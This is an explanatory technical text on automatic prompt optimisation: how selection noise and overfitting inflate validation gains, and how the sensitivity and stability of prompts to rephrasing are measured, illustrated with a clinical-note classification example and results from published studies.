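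Both methods gained 6.0 points on the MATH-500 validation problems. GEPA compared three candidates on 100 problems and kept 4.36 points of its gain on the test, while SkillOpt scored 20 candidates on 50 problems and kept almost none. GEPA's winning prompt included instructions to print only the boxed answer and to give exact values instead of decimals. Much of its gain therefore came from writing answers in a form the scoring program accepts, which helps on any problem in the collection.

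On HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted an edit for a gain of 0.8 points, far below the noise estimate. The edit added an instruction to include qualifying phrases in answers. This made the answers longer, and F1 penalises extra words.

A result with Qwen is harder to explain by selection noise. One SkillOpt edit raised validation F1 on HotpotQA from 0.620 to 0.776, but test F1 fell by 3.22 points. Under the formula, a lucky gain of 15.6 points with 20 candidates and 100 questions would require an s of 0.64, about twice its value in the DeepSeek search. The starting validation score was also 20 points below the one-line prompt's test score. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the chance selection of 100 questions, so the two scores may come from different conditions. Giummarra and colleagues did not keep a noise simulation for Qwen, and they warn against using the formula as a threshold for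 accepting prompts. Each result comes from a single search.

### Answers gained and answers lost

*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much of the gain usually survives across a wider range of tasks. It used GPT-5 to rewrite prompts for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini on five benchmarks. In the 17 runs that returned an edited prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test, so about two-thirds of the gain survived. Three of the 12 runs that gained on validation lost accuracy on test. The validation sets had only 14 to 32 examples, and the optimiser saw the results on them after the first round, so some of the drop in gain from validation to test may come from fitting the prompt to those examples.

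Mitra and Mahmud also counted how many individual answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, a total they called churn. On a test of whether statements count as hearsay under US law, the new prompt for GPT-4o-mini fixed eight of 49 answers and broke nine. The number of correct answers fell by only one, although more than a third of the answers had changed.

Churn, the share of examples that change, largely determines the size of selection noise. When every answer is either right or wrong, s is close to the square root of churn. On the hearsay task, churn was 35% for GPT-4o-mini and 27% for GPT-4.1 Mini, so s was about 0.59 and 0.51. With three candidates and 25 validation questions, the formula gives selection noise of 17 and 15 points. Validation accuracy rose by 12 and 20 points, while test accuracy changed by −2 and +2.

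Telling the optimiser which answers its last edit had fixed or broken reduced churn by about 40% on this task, but did not improve test accuracy. Showing it the test examples raised accuracy on them from 73.4% to 95.3%, so a leak from the test set can produce a far bigger false gain than selection noise.

### A memorised answer key that earned nothing

An optimiser that reads training examples can copy their answers into the prompt. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found this when they used GEPA on a system that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. A report scored zero if its main answer was wrong. Otherwise its score, from 0 to 1, depended mainly on whether the cited pages existed, were relevant and supported the claims. Language models judged relevance and support. The study used 24 training,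 24 validation and 500 test tasks, with no topic in more than one set.

In the first search, the average score rose from 0.672 to 0.874 on validation, a gain of 0.202. On test it rose from 0.702 to 0.781, a gain of 0.079 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.051 to 0.107. Two further searches gained 0.130 and 0.112 on test. The improvement therefore held on new examples, but the first search's gain on validation was about 2.6 times its gain on test.

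Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. The list could hardly have helped on the validation questions, which covered different topics. When Lumer and colleagues tested the prompt on the 24 training questions, it gained only 0.090, about the same as on new topics. The share of correct answers stayed at 92%, so including the answers had not raised it.

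They attribute the gap between validation and test to choosing a prompt using only a few tasks and noisy judges, and the formula supports this. Their test results imply that s is about 0.32. With six new candidates and 24 tasks, the formula gives a gap of 0.12, close to the observed 0.123. The gap varied from 0.034 to 0.160 across the three searches, as expected if luck caused it.

The useful parts of the prompt were general rules, such as attaching one citation to each claim and checking that the page supports it. On 100 test tasks, the full prompt gained 0.083 and a version without the answer list gained 0.047, but the sample was too small to show that the gains differ.

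The form of the feedback mattered too. When the optimiser model received one overall number per task instead of a breakdown by fault type, the average validation score still rose by 0.040, but the test score fell by 0.021. This comparison used only two searches for each kind of feedback. If the result holds up, adding a stability score to the objective could help a search choose between prompts without helping the optimiser model write better ones.

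### Prompts that collect narrow rules

A prompt that does well on a fresh test set may still fail under distribution shift. *TextReg* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens because optimisers keep adding rules that suit particular training examples. In the hospital example, a rule to ignore relatives' illnesses is useful for notes from any department, but a rule to skip the second paragraph, added because the lung clinic's template puts family history there, could make the model miss the diagnosis in an emergency department note.

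Fu and colleagues define a penalty for such prompts:

penalty = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of the rules)

A rule's scope is its average relevance, from 0 to 1, across the inputs the prompt should handle. A 200-token prompt with an average scope of 0.9 has a penalty of 200 × (1 − 0.9) = 20. If it grows to 600 tokens and its average scope falls to 0.5, the penalty rises to 600 × (1 − 0.5) = 300. The ideal search would minimise training error plus λ times this penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts.

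TextReg, their optimiser, never calculates the penalty, because it has no direct way to measure scope. It uses written feedback instead:

1. A model sorts each criticism of the prompt into a general rule, a patch for one case or a matter of style, and keeps only the general rules. A record of earlier criticisms shows which ones keep coming back.
2. After each rewrite, the program measures how much the prompt has grown, and a model judges whether its rules have become narrower.
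3. If either has happened, the next rewrite includes an instruction to shorten the prompt or make its rules more general. Corrections needed for the task take priority.

The experiments optimised prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five or seven. They also took prompts optimised on GSM8K and tested them on two other sets of arithmetic problems. TextReg scored higher than TextGrad in 23 of 24 comparisons across four target models and six test sets. Llama-3.1-8B tracked seven shuffled objects with 76.6% accuracy using TextReg's prompts and 66.7% using TextGrad's. The differences on arithmetic were mostly below one point.

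A fixed chain-of-thought prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step, beat TextGrad's optimised prompts in 14 of the 24 comparisons. On the easier tasks, optimisation often produced a prompt that was worse than a generic instruction. The fixed prompt also beat TextReg on both arithmetic sets with Phi-3.5-Mini.

Fu and colleagues developed all the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and tested them on other models, so these results do not separate the effect of new tasks from the effect of changing models. The target models were also small and are now old.

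### Prompts fitted to a metric

IFBench uses a program to check whether answers obey exact constraints, such as including a keyword. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an optimiser model on 64 related questions. By step 500, the optimiser had written a prompt that reads like a list of the program's checks, telling the target model to limit capital letters, begin and end with the specified word, and write nothing after the final word.

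However, that is weak evidence of a harmful fit, because the prompt already contained similar clauses before training, and accuracy on constraints absent from the training questions rose from 34.7% to 38.6%. Training on fewer questions gives clearer evidence. Without optimisation, the target model scored 35.0% on IFBench.

| Training questions | Gain on those questions (points) | IFBench accuracy |
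|---|---|---|
| 64 | 15 | 39.5% |
| 16 | 18 | 37.4% |
| 4 | 25 | 35.7% |
| 1 | 38 | 35.4% |

With a single question, the search achieved its largest training gain and almost no improvement on the test.

On competition mathematics, though, two training questions worked better than thirty. Gao and colleagues explain this by separating real differences between prompts from luck. Suppose a search tries N candidate prompts on one question and samples M answers with each. If pᵢ is candidate i's true chance of success, the expected variance of the measured scores is:

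(N − 1)/N · average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/M + variance of the pᵢ

The first term is chance variation between answers, and the second is the real difference between prompts. On IFBench, a prompt that helps with one question tends to help with others, so the real differences remain visible across many questions. In mathematics, a prompt that helps with one problem may hurt on another. These effects largely cancel when averaged over 30 problems, so the search selects prompts mostly by chance.

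Training on all 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition left accuracy on the 2025 problems at its starting level of about 47%. The p1 method instead trains on the few questions on which candidate prompts differ most. Training on two different pairs of questions chosen this way produced prompts that scored 54.0% and 50.1% on the 2025 problems, while training on single questions produced scores of 47.8% and 45.0%. A small set of well-chosen questions can thus guide an optimiser, but it is a poor basis for estimating how well the resulting prompt will work elsewhere.

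### What a generalisation bound guarantees

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on the gap between measured error and error on new examples. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, derived bounds for searches with few examples. They use m of the n examples to write a "prior prompt", a text that steers a language model towards plausible instructions for the task. The model then assigns a probability to each candidate prompt as a continuation of that text. For one chosen prompt, with answers scored as right or wrong, their theorem comes down to:

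average gap ≤ √( L / (2(n − m)) )

L is minus the natural logarithm of the chosen prompt's probability, averaged over possible samples of data. It is small for plain wording to which the model assigns a high probability. In their experiment on detecting hate speech, "Is this hate speech?" had an L of about 17, while a long prompt listing protected characteristics had an L of about 83. With 200 examples left after writing the prior prompt, those values would limit the average gap to 21 and 46 points, respectively.

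The reason is that a search that favours likely prompts has fewer ways to fit the examples by luck. This is closely related to selection noise. If all k candidates were equally likely, L would be ln k, and with m = 0 the limit would equal the earlier formula with s = 0.5.

The guarantee assumes that the examples are independent and come from the same source as future ones, so it does not cover distribution shift. The prior prompt must not depend on the n − m examples used in the bound. The theorem also requires that the loss not take extreme values too often, a condition that right-or-wrong scoring always meets. The bound applies to the exact wording of the chosen prompt, not to rephrasings.

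Madras and colleagues tested the idea with Gemini 2.0 Flash, using ProTeGi to minimise a related bound at 90% confidence. The best bound on the error rate was 46.8%, while the actual error on test examples was 11.2%, so the bound is far too loose to show whether a prompt is ready for use. A search for accuracy alone chose the long prompt. Its test error was only 14.1%, but its bound was above 100% and so guaranteed nothing. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlapped, so the experiment does not show that minimising the bound gives better prompts.

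### Choosing by repeated resampling

In *ESPO*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the final choice depend less on luck. Their optimiser sorts all the training errors into three to seven patterns and writes candidate prompts in four ways, including one that merges redundant rules and another that softens rules the model applies too often. It then compares up to ten candidates on 30 validation examples.

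ESPO makes the choice by bootstrap resampling. It draws 30 examples at random with replacement from the original 30, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It records which candidate scores highest on that sample, repeats this 20 times and keeps the candidate with the most wins. Ties go to the shorter prompt. A candidate that leads only because of one or two examples loses its lead in many of the resamples.

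With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the target model, ESPO averaged 74.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 70.9% for GEPA, and its prompts were 47% shorter. All the searches began with deliberately bad prompts, including one that told the model to refuse to answer, so the results mainly measure how well each method recovers from a poor start. When Liu and colleagues put a length limit on GEPA, its prompts became 38% shorter but its average accuracy hardly changed. Shortening a prompt is evidently not enough to improve accuracy, which fits Fu and colleagues' view that the scope of the rules matters as well as their length.

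It is unclear how much the resampling contributed. Liu and colleagues tested the method without it on only one task, classifying the sentiment of tweets. The full method scored 74.8%. Without resampling, it scored 70.6% in one test and 73.8% in another, with what appears to be the same set-up. Each score has a margin of error of almost four points, so the benefit could be substantial or close to zero.

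The theory behind the method is also weaker than it looks. Resampling 30 examples 20 times adds no new examples and cannot remove luck already in the original 30. But the theory's bound on selection error shrinks as the number of resamples grows, as if the 20 resamples were worth 600 examples. The theory also assumes that the truly best candidate wins more than half of the resamples. This is least likely when the candidates are close, which is when selection noise matters most. Liu and colleagues describe the bound as an explanation of their design, not a tight guarantee.

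ESPO calls this procedure "stability selection", but it tests stability only when the examples change. Every resample uses the same wording of the prompt, so a prompt could win all 20 resamples and still fail when someone rephrases it.

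## How are sensitivity and consistency measured?

To measure how sensitive a prompt is, researchers write several rephrasings of it, run every wording on the same examples and summarize the answers as one number. Some measures compare the accuracy of the wordings. Others compare the answers one example at a time, or use the model's confidence or its repeated outputs. These measures can rank the same prompts in different orders, so whether one prompt counts as more stable than another depends on the measure used.

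### Accuracy across rephrasings

In the hospital example, candidate F won the search. Here it is again with three rephrasings:

- F: "Answer yes if the note names interstitial lung disease in the patient or reports honeycombing. Ignore relatives' illnesses. Otherwise answer no."
- F1: "Say yes if the note reports honeycombing or names interstitial lung disease in the patient. Disregard illnesses in relatives. In all other cases, say no."
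- F2: "Does the note name interstitial lung disease in the patient or report honeycombing? Reply yes if so and no if not. Relatives' illnesses do not count."
- F3: "Your answer is yes when the note names interstitial lung disease in the patient or reports honeycombing, and no otherwise. Leave out relatives' illnesses."

Suppose the target model gives these answers on ten notes, with its mistakes in bold:

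| Note | Right answer | F | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | **no** | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | **no** | **no** | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | yes | **no** |
| 6 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 7 | no | no | no | no | no |
| 8 | no | no | no | **yes** | no |
| 9 | no | no | **yes** | no | no |
| 10 | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** |
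| Correct | | 9 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

If a₁ to aₘ are the accuracies of the m wordings, the simplest measures are:

mean = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ) / m

worst = min aⱼ, best = max aⱼ

spread = best − worst

For F, the mean is 75%, the worst is 60%, the best is 90% and the spread is 30 points. All four measures need labelled examples. They use only each wording's total, so they don't change when errors move from one note to another.

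Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, recommend different measures for different users. The best accuracy suits a developer who will build one fixed prompt into a product, provided that fresh examples confirm it. The mean suits a company describing a new model to people who will write their own prompts. For products that serve many purposes, they combine the two:

combined score = best × (1 − (best − mean))

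F scores 0.90 × (1 − 0.15) = 0.765. The correction can be large. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B-Instruct scored 0.74 with the best wording but averaged 0.17 across wordings, so its combined score is 0.32.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) introduced performance spread. Its program, FormatSpread, estimates the spread without running every variant on every example. FormatSpread changes only a prompt's layout, such as capital letters, colons, line breaks and option numbering, using fixed rules that preserve the meaning. Like ProTeGi, it treats the choice of what to test next as a bandit problem. In each round, it draws a plausible accuracy at random for each layout, based on the results so far, and tests the layout with the highest draw on new examples. It uses half its budget to find the best layout this way and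 the other half to find the worst.

Spread depends on the highest and lowest scores, so it tends to grow as researchers try more wordings. Two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same number of wordings.

Textual sharpness measures the drop from a prompt to its worst rephrasing. Wan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Magic Words*, define a neighbourhood B(p, ρ) as all the prompts within distance ρ of prompt p. The distance might count changed words or compare numerical representations of meaning. If L(p) is the prompt's average loss, which is its error rate when answers are simply right or wrong, the worst loss in the neighbourhood is:

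L_S(p, ρ) = max over p′ ∈ B(p, ρ) of L(p′)

Textual sharpness is then L_S(p, ρ) − L(p). If F's neighbourhood contains only its three rephrasings, its sharpness is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. This equals F's spread because F is the most accurate of the four wordings. A real neighbourhood is far too large to run in full, so Wan and colleagues sample some rephrasings and take the worst of those. The sample can miss a worse wording.

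A prompt with low sharpness can still be less accurate than one with higher sharpness. If a prompt has 70% accuracy and all its rephrasings score at least 70%, its sharpness is zero. A prompt that scores 90% but falls to 80% under its worst rephrasing has a sharpness of 0.1, although 80% is still above the first prompt's 70%. Wan and colleagues describe lowering the worst loss and shrinking the gap as equivalent aims, but in this example the first aim means choosing the 90% prompt and the second means choosing the 70% prompt.

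### Agreement on each example

The flip rate compares the original prompt's answers with those of its rephrasings. With n examples and r rephrasings, it is:

flip rate = (number of answers that differ from the original prompt's) / (n · r)

F1 differs from F on two notes, F2 on three and F3 on one. The flip rate is therefore 6/30, or 20%.

PromptSensiScore (PSS), introduced by Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, gives no special place to the original prompt. It compares every pair of wordings on every example. Let Yⱼ be 1 if wording j gives the right answer and 0 if not. For one example and m wordings:

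S = (sum of |Yⱼ − Yₖ| over all pairs of wordings) / (m(m − 1)/2)

PSS is the average of S over all examples. Four wordings make six pairs. On note 4, two wordings are right and two are wrong, so four of the six pairs disagree and S is 0.67. On notes 3, 5, 8 and 9, one wording disagrees with the other three, so S is 0.5. On the other five notes, S is 0. PSS is therefore (0.67 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.27.

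For tasks with no single right answer, Y can be a quality score between 0 and 1 from a judge model. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a PSS below 0.1 as high robustness. Their main experiments used twelve wordings. With right-or-wrong scoring, PSS is highest when six wordings give right answers and six give wrong ones, which makes 36 of the 66 pairs disagree. The highest possible PSS in those experiments was therefore about 0.55, not 1.

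PSS compares correctness, so it normally needs labels. If a model picks wrong option B with one wording of a multiple-choice question and wrong option C with another, it counts as consistent because both answers are wrong. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so PSS equals disagreement between answers, and researchers can calculate it without labels.

### Which prompt is most stable?

Suppose the hospital also tests candidates D and E from its search, each with three rephrasings, on the same ten notes. D and its rephrasings each get eight notes right, but no two of them get the same note wrong. E gets notes 3, 4 and 10 wrong, and its three rephrasings all get notes 8 and 10 wrong.

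| Measure | F | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 75% | 80% | 77.5% |
| Worst accuracy | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Best accuracy | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Spread (points) | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Textual sharpness (points) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| PSS | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

D has the lowest spread, E the lowest PSS and F the lowest flip rate. Spread and flip rate rank the three prompts in opposite orders. Rephrasing D changes two in five answers but leaves its accuracy the same, because each corrected answer is offset by a new mistake on another question.

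Flip rate and PSS also give conflicting results for E and F. The answers from E's rephrasings match one another but differ from E's. This raises the flip rate more than PSS, because the flip rate compares every rephrasing with E, while half the pairs in PSS don't include E. The flip rate is more useful to a hospital that already uses one prompt and wants to know what an edit would change, while PSS is more useful if several departments will each write their own version.

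The same conflict occurs in published results, though between models instead of prompts. *SCORE* (2025) tested models with ten prompts on AGIEval, a collection of questions from human exams. Accuracy ranged over 7.6 points for Qwen-2 7B and 10.5 points for the larger Qwen-2 72B, so the small model looks steadier by this measure. But its consistency rate was only 61.5%, compared with 80.5% for the large model.

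Sadrieh argues for measuring variation on individual examples instead of looking for the worst wording overall. A doctor who will act on the answer for one patient needs that answer to be stable, while a stable total is enough for someone who needs only the number of patients with lung disease.

### Confidence and repeated outputs

A model can give the same answer to two wordings but be much less sure of one of them. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measure such changes through the probabilities that the model assigns to its responses. Let x₁ to x_N be the wordings, each joined to the same input, let yⱼ be the response to xⱼ and let Lⱼ be its length in tokens. For one input:

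ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) · | log( P(yⱼ | xᵢ) / P(yⱼ | xⱼ) ) |

The fraction inside the logarithm shows how much more or less likely a response becomes when the prompt that produced it is reworded. Dividing by length keeps long responses from dominating. POSIX is the average of ψ over all inputs.

Suppose the model answers "yes" to a note with probability 0.95 under F and 0.55 under F1, and "yes" is a single token. The two answers match, so the flip rate and PSS are zero, but ψ is |ln(0.55/0.95)| = 0.55. The probability fell by a factor of about 1.7, and a slightly different note might have produced a different answer.

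Chatterjee and colleagues used POSIX on eight open-weight models. For the chat version of Llama-3 8B, changing the template gave a POSIX of 1.05 on multiple-choice questions, while rewording gave 0.13. On open-ended instructions, changing the template gave 0.15 and rewording gave 0.41. A low score for one kind of rephrasing is therefore weak evidence of a low score for another.

Computing POSIX requires the probability, given one wording of a prompt, of a response that the model generated for another wording, and not every commercial service provides this. POSIX also doesn't measure meaning, so two responses with the same content in different words can raise the score as much as two responses that contradict each other.

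Semantic stability leaves the prompt unchanged and compares the meaning of repeated outputs. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Stability Matters*, run a prompt N times and pass each output through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings usually get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction. With vᵢ as the vector of output i:

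S(p) = 2/(N(N − 1)) · (sum of cos(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs of outputs)

If three summaries of one note have pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the semantic stability is their mean, 0.85. This measure works for long texts that would almost never match word for word.

The measure's accuracy depends on the embedding model. Chen, Yu and colleagues chose embeddings because comparing word probabilities might treat "I agree with the statement" and "I do not agree with the statement" as similar. Embedding models can also place a sentence close to its negation, so the average could be high even when outputs contradict each other about the diagnosis. At temperature zero, repeated outputs are usually almost identical, so nearly every prompt looks stable.

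### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

The flip rate, POSIX and semantic stability need no labels, so the hospital could calculate a flip rate on thousands of notes that no physician has reviewed. But without labels, these measures cannot distinguish consistently right answers from consistently wrong ones. All four wordings of F get note 10 wrong, but note 10 counts the same as note 1 in the flip rate.

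A prompt and its rephrasings might all lead the model to answer yes to every note. The flip rate, PSS, spread and textual sharpness would then be zero and semantic stability would be 1, but accuracy on the ten notes would be only 50%. PSS and spread would give the prompt a perfect score even though they use labels. Only a measure of the level of accuracy, such as mean or worst-case accuracy, would reveal the problem, so a search that rewards stability also needs a term for accuracy.

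### Early measurements

The best-known figures come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Sclar and colleagues found that changing only the prompt's layout produced a spread of up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. The median spread was much smaller, at 7.5 points across 53 tasks and several models, with ten layouts each. For GPT-3.5, with 320 layouts, the median spread was 6.4 points and the maximum was 56.

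Mizrahi and colleagues ran a much larger test with 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million instances (an instance is one model answering one example with one wording). They had a model paraphrase the instructions and checked the results by hand, which left an average of 240 paraphrases per task in one benchmark and 175 in another. On 15 of the 25 tasks in those two benchmarks, they found two wordings that ranked the models by accuracy in mostly opposite orders. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" lowered the score of one version of Flan-T5, a small Google model, by an average of 28 points and raised that of a larger version by 46.

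Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, tested Llama-2-70B-chat on eleven wordings of each user request, the original and ten paraphrases. They scored each answer by the estimated chance that GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, would rate it above one of GPT-4 Turbo's own. The score averaged 54.86% for the best wording of each request and 9.38% for the worst, a gap of 45.48 points.

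These figures are not comparable with a FormatSpread result. Sclar and colleagues applied each layout to a whole task and compared the totals, whereas Cao and colleagues took the best and worst wording for each request and then averaged. In the hospital example, candidate D has a spread of zero by the first method. But every note has at least one wording that succeeds, and eight of the ten have at least one that fails, so by the second method its best accuracy is 100%, its worst is 20% and the gap is 80 points. Choosing the extremes for each request also includes any chance variation between answers in the gap.

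Cao and colleagues also tried to predict which wording would fail. The three sizes of Llama-2 shared the same worst wording on only about 2% of requests, and neither the model's internal states nor the probability it assigned to the text reliably predicted failure. The hospital would therefore have to measure sensitivity again after changing models.

### How much comes from rigid scoring?

A model may give the right answer in a form that the scoring program does not accept. If one prompt wording produces such answers more often, measured accuracy falls even though the model's answers are correct just as often. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier work.

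The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates each. The templates differed in wording, in how they requested the answer, and in details such as whether the options were labelled with letters or numbers. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the listed options, without reading its reply. The alternative was to let the model reply freely and have Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether the reply matched the right answer.

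For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, accuracy under the traditional method ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

A judge is not always necessary. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the traditional program recognised equivalent expressions, and the ranking was about as stable as with the judge. Judges also make errors. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 2.0 points, compared with 0.5 when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

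Rigid scoring probably explains some of the most striking results that Mizrahi and colleagues reported. They asked text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, which of two words rhymed with a third. Its accuracy was 8% when a comma came before the two options and 85% when a colon did. Guessing would give 50%, so 8% suggests that the model often replied in a form the scoring script rejected.

Errors from rigid answer matching cannot explain all of the measured sensitivity. Cao and colleagues used a judge model and still found a large performance gap between prompts, although their method exaggerates the gap. Zhuo and colleagues used a model to extract the answers on MATH, which reduces matching errors, and the models they tested were still sensitive to the prompt.

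The human checks by Hua and colleagues also reveal changes that their main measure misses. That measure is the standard deviation of total accuracy, in which answers gained and lost cancel out, as they do with spread. People graded the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all twelve templates. Only 73% of all the questions received the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template.

That is a strict test, since one exception among twelve is enough to fail it. Their figures also make it possible to limit how often two templates chosen at random would disagree, which is the same quantity as PSS. The lower limit assumes that only one template differs on each affected question, so that 11 of the 66 pairs disagree. For the upper limit, they report Fleiss's kappa (κ), a measure of agreement beyond chance. If a is the overall share of right answers, then:

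disagreement = (1 − κ) · 2a(1 − a)

Disagreement is at most (1 − κ)/2, because 2a(1 − a) is at most 1/2. The table uses this upper bound unless assuming an even split on every affected question gives a lower one, in which case it uses the lower bound.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates | Possible disagreement between two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 2–7% |
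| ARC-Challenge (school science) | Gemma-2 | 86% | 2–8% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | Gemma-2 | 80% | 3–11% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 5–11% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 6–14% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Gemma-2 | 52% | 8–16% |

Across all six benchmarks, the limits are about 4% and 9%. The models ran without random sampling, so chance variation between runs should not account for these changes. With 50 questions per benchmark, each row is imprecise, but together the rows support a middle position, in which better scoring removes most of the very large swings in total accuracy but leaves a smaller number of answers that depend on the wording. These answers are more common on some of the harder benchmarks.

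A badly formatted answer can be a real failure in use. If the hospital's register accepts only "yes" or "no", a reply of "The note documents honeycombing" leaves the field empty. Rigid scoring is then the right way to test the whole system, but it can mark an answer wrong even when the model understood the note. Someone measuring a prompt could report results from both rigid scoring and scoring by meaning to see how much of the sensitivity comes from formatting.

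### Newer models

GPT-4.1-mini, one of the two newest models in the study by Hua and colleagues, averaged 96% on ARC-Challenge, with a standard deviation of about half a point across templates. On MATH, however, rephrasing changed whether its answer was right on about a third of the problems. An easy benchmark can make a model look stable because the model gets almost every answer right.

Rewording the inputs still affected a wide range of models from 2024 and earlier. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks five times, then tested 34 models. The models' ranking stayed fairly stable, but their scores fell significantly. The researchers scored answers by the most probable token, which is open to the objection about rigid scoring. But they kept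 the instruction and answer format the same, so formatting is a less likely cause of the fall than in studies that changed the template. The models may also have seen the original questions during training.

In a 2026 experiment, Heston and Hwang gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same clinical facts in two layouts. The result also suggests that layout still affects recent models. The experiment tested the layout of the input on a single medical scale, so it doesn't provide a general rate of sensitivity to rephrased prompts.

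### When a rephrasing changes the task

The other possible artefact is a rephrasing that changes the meaning, as "documents" and "diagnoses" did in rephrasings B and C of prompt A. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives an example in which deleting one word, the "not" in "Do not postpone what you seek to do", reverses the instruction. A neighbourhood based on the number of changed words can therefore include prompts for a different task.

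Some studies largely avoid this problem. Sclar and colleagues changed only the layout, and Cao and colleagues reviewed and corrected every paraphrase by hand. Mizrahi and colleagues had annotators check automatic paraphrases, and the annotators accepted 90% for one benchmark and 84% for another. Removing the faulty paraphrases barely changed how the evaluated models ranked by mean, best or combined score, so Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that manual checking may be unnecessary.

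That conclusion does not extend to worst-case measures. A few faulty paraphrases among 200 have little effect on a mean, but worst accuracy, spread and textual sharpness can each depend on a single wording. If one automatic paraphrase in ten is faulty and the faults are independent, a set of ten has about a 65% chance of containing at least one faulty paraphrase. At the 84% acceptance rate, the chance is about 80%. A faulty paraphrase is also likely to score badly, because it specifies a different task. The hospital could guard against this with little effort by having a physician read the lowest-scoring paraphrase before anyone treats its score as evidence of a fragile prompt.

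## Does making a prompt more stable cost accuracy?

Making a prompt more stable can reduce its accuracy, but it is uncertain by how much. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) added a flipped-answer penalty to the objective of a prompt search. The flip rate fell in eight of nine tests, but accuracy fell in seven. Other researchers report that accuracy and stability rise together. These findings come from different comparisons, so they conflict less than they seem to.

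Comparing models shows whether the more accurate model is also steadier. Comparing prompts for one model shows whether the hospital's more accurate prompt is also the more stable one. Following a search shows what happens to accuracy when the objective starts to reward stability. These invented figures show how the answers can differ:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | P | 70% | 30% |
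| Small | Q | 66% | 20% |
| Large | P | 90% | 10% |
| Large | Q | 86% | 4% |

The large model is more accurate and more stable than the small one. With either model, replacing prompt P with prompt Q improves stability but lowers accuracy by four points.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues found something similar on a task about patients' charts. Larger models tended to be more accurate and more stable, but prompts for a single model, Llama 3 70B, had very different flip rates even when their accuracy was similar. They don't report a correlation between accuracy and flip rate across prompts. They used at most 100 examples and three rephrasings of each prompt, so chance probably explains part of the differences in flip rate.

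### Why accurate prompts are often stable

A prompt and its rephrasing can give different answers only where at least one of them is wrong, and they must differ wherever exactly one is right. If e is the prompt's error rate and e′ is the average error rate of its rephrasings, then:

|e − e′| ≤ flip rate ≤ e + e′

If a prompt and all its rephrasings are 95% accurate, the flip rate can't exceed 10%. If they are all 70% accurate, it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. High accuracy therefore guarantees stability only when it holds under every wording. For example, a prompt with 95% accuracy whose rephrasings average 60% must have a flip rate of at least 35%.

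Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, looked for a link between quality and stability in 132,000 prompts. They took 12,000 instructions for tasks including coding, creative writing and calculation, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten variants of each. Two variants were paraphrases, two added irrelevant background, two changed the style, two made the request vaguer and two added typos and other mistakes. Qwen-plus responded to every version, and Grok-4-fast scored the responses from 1 to 100, giving most weight to accuracy and relevance.

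For each instruction, Xie and colleagues calculated the mean and standard deviation of its 11 scores. The line of best fit was:

mean score = 93.6 − 1.083 × standard deviation

The formula gives a mean score of about 88 for an instruction with a standard deviation of 5, and about 72 for one with a standard deviation of 20. The line explains 70% of the variation in mean scores. Xie and colleagues call the relationship a scaling law and conclude that prompts with higher average performance are more robust.

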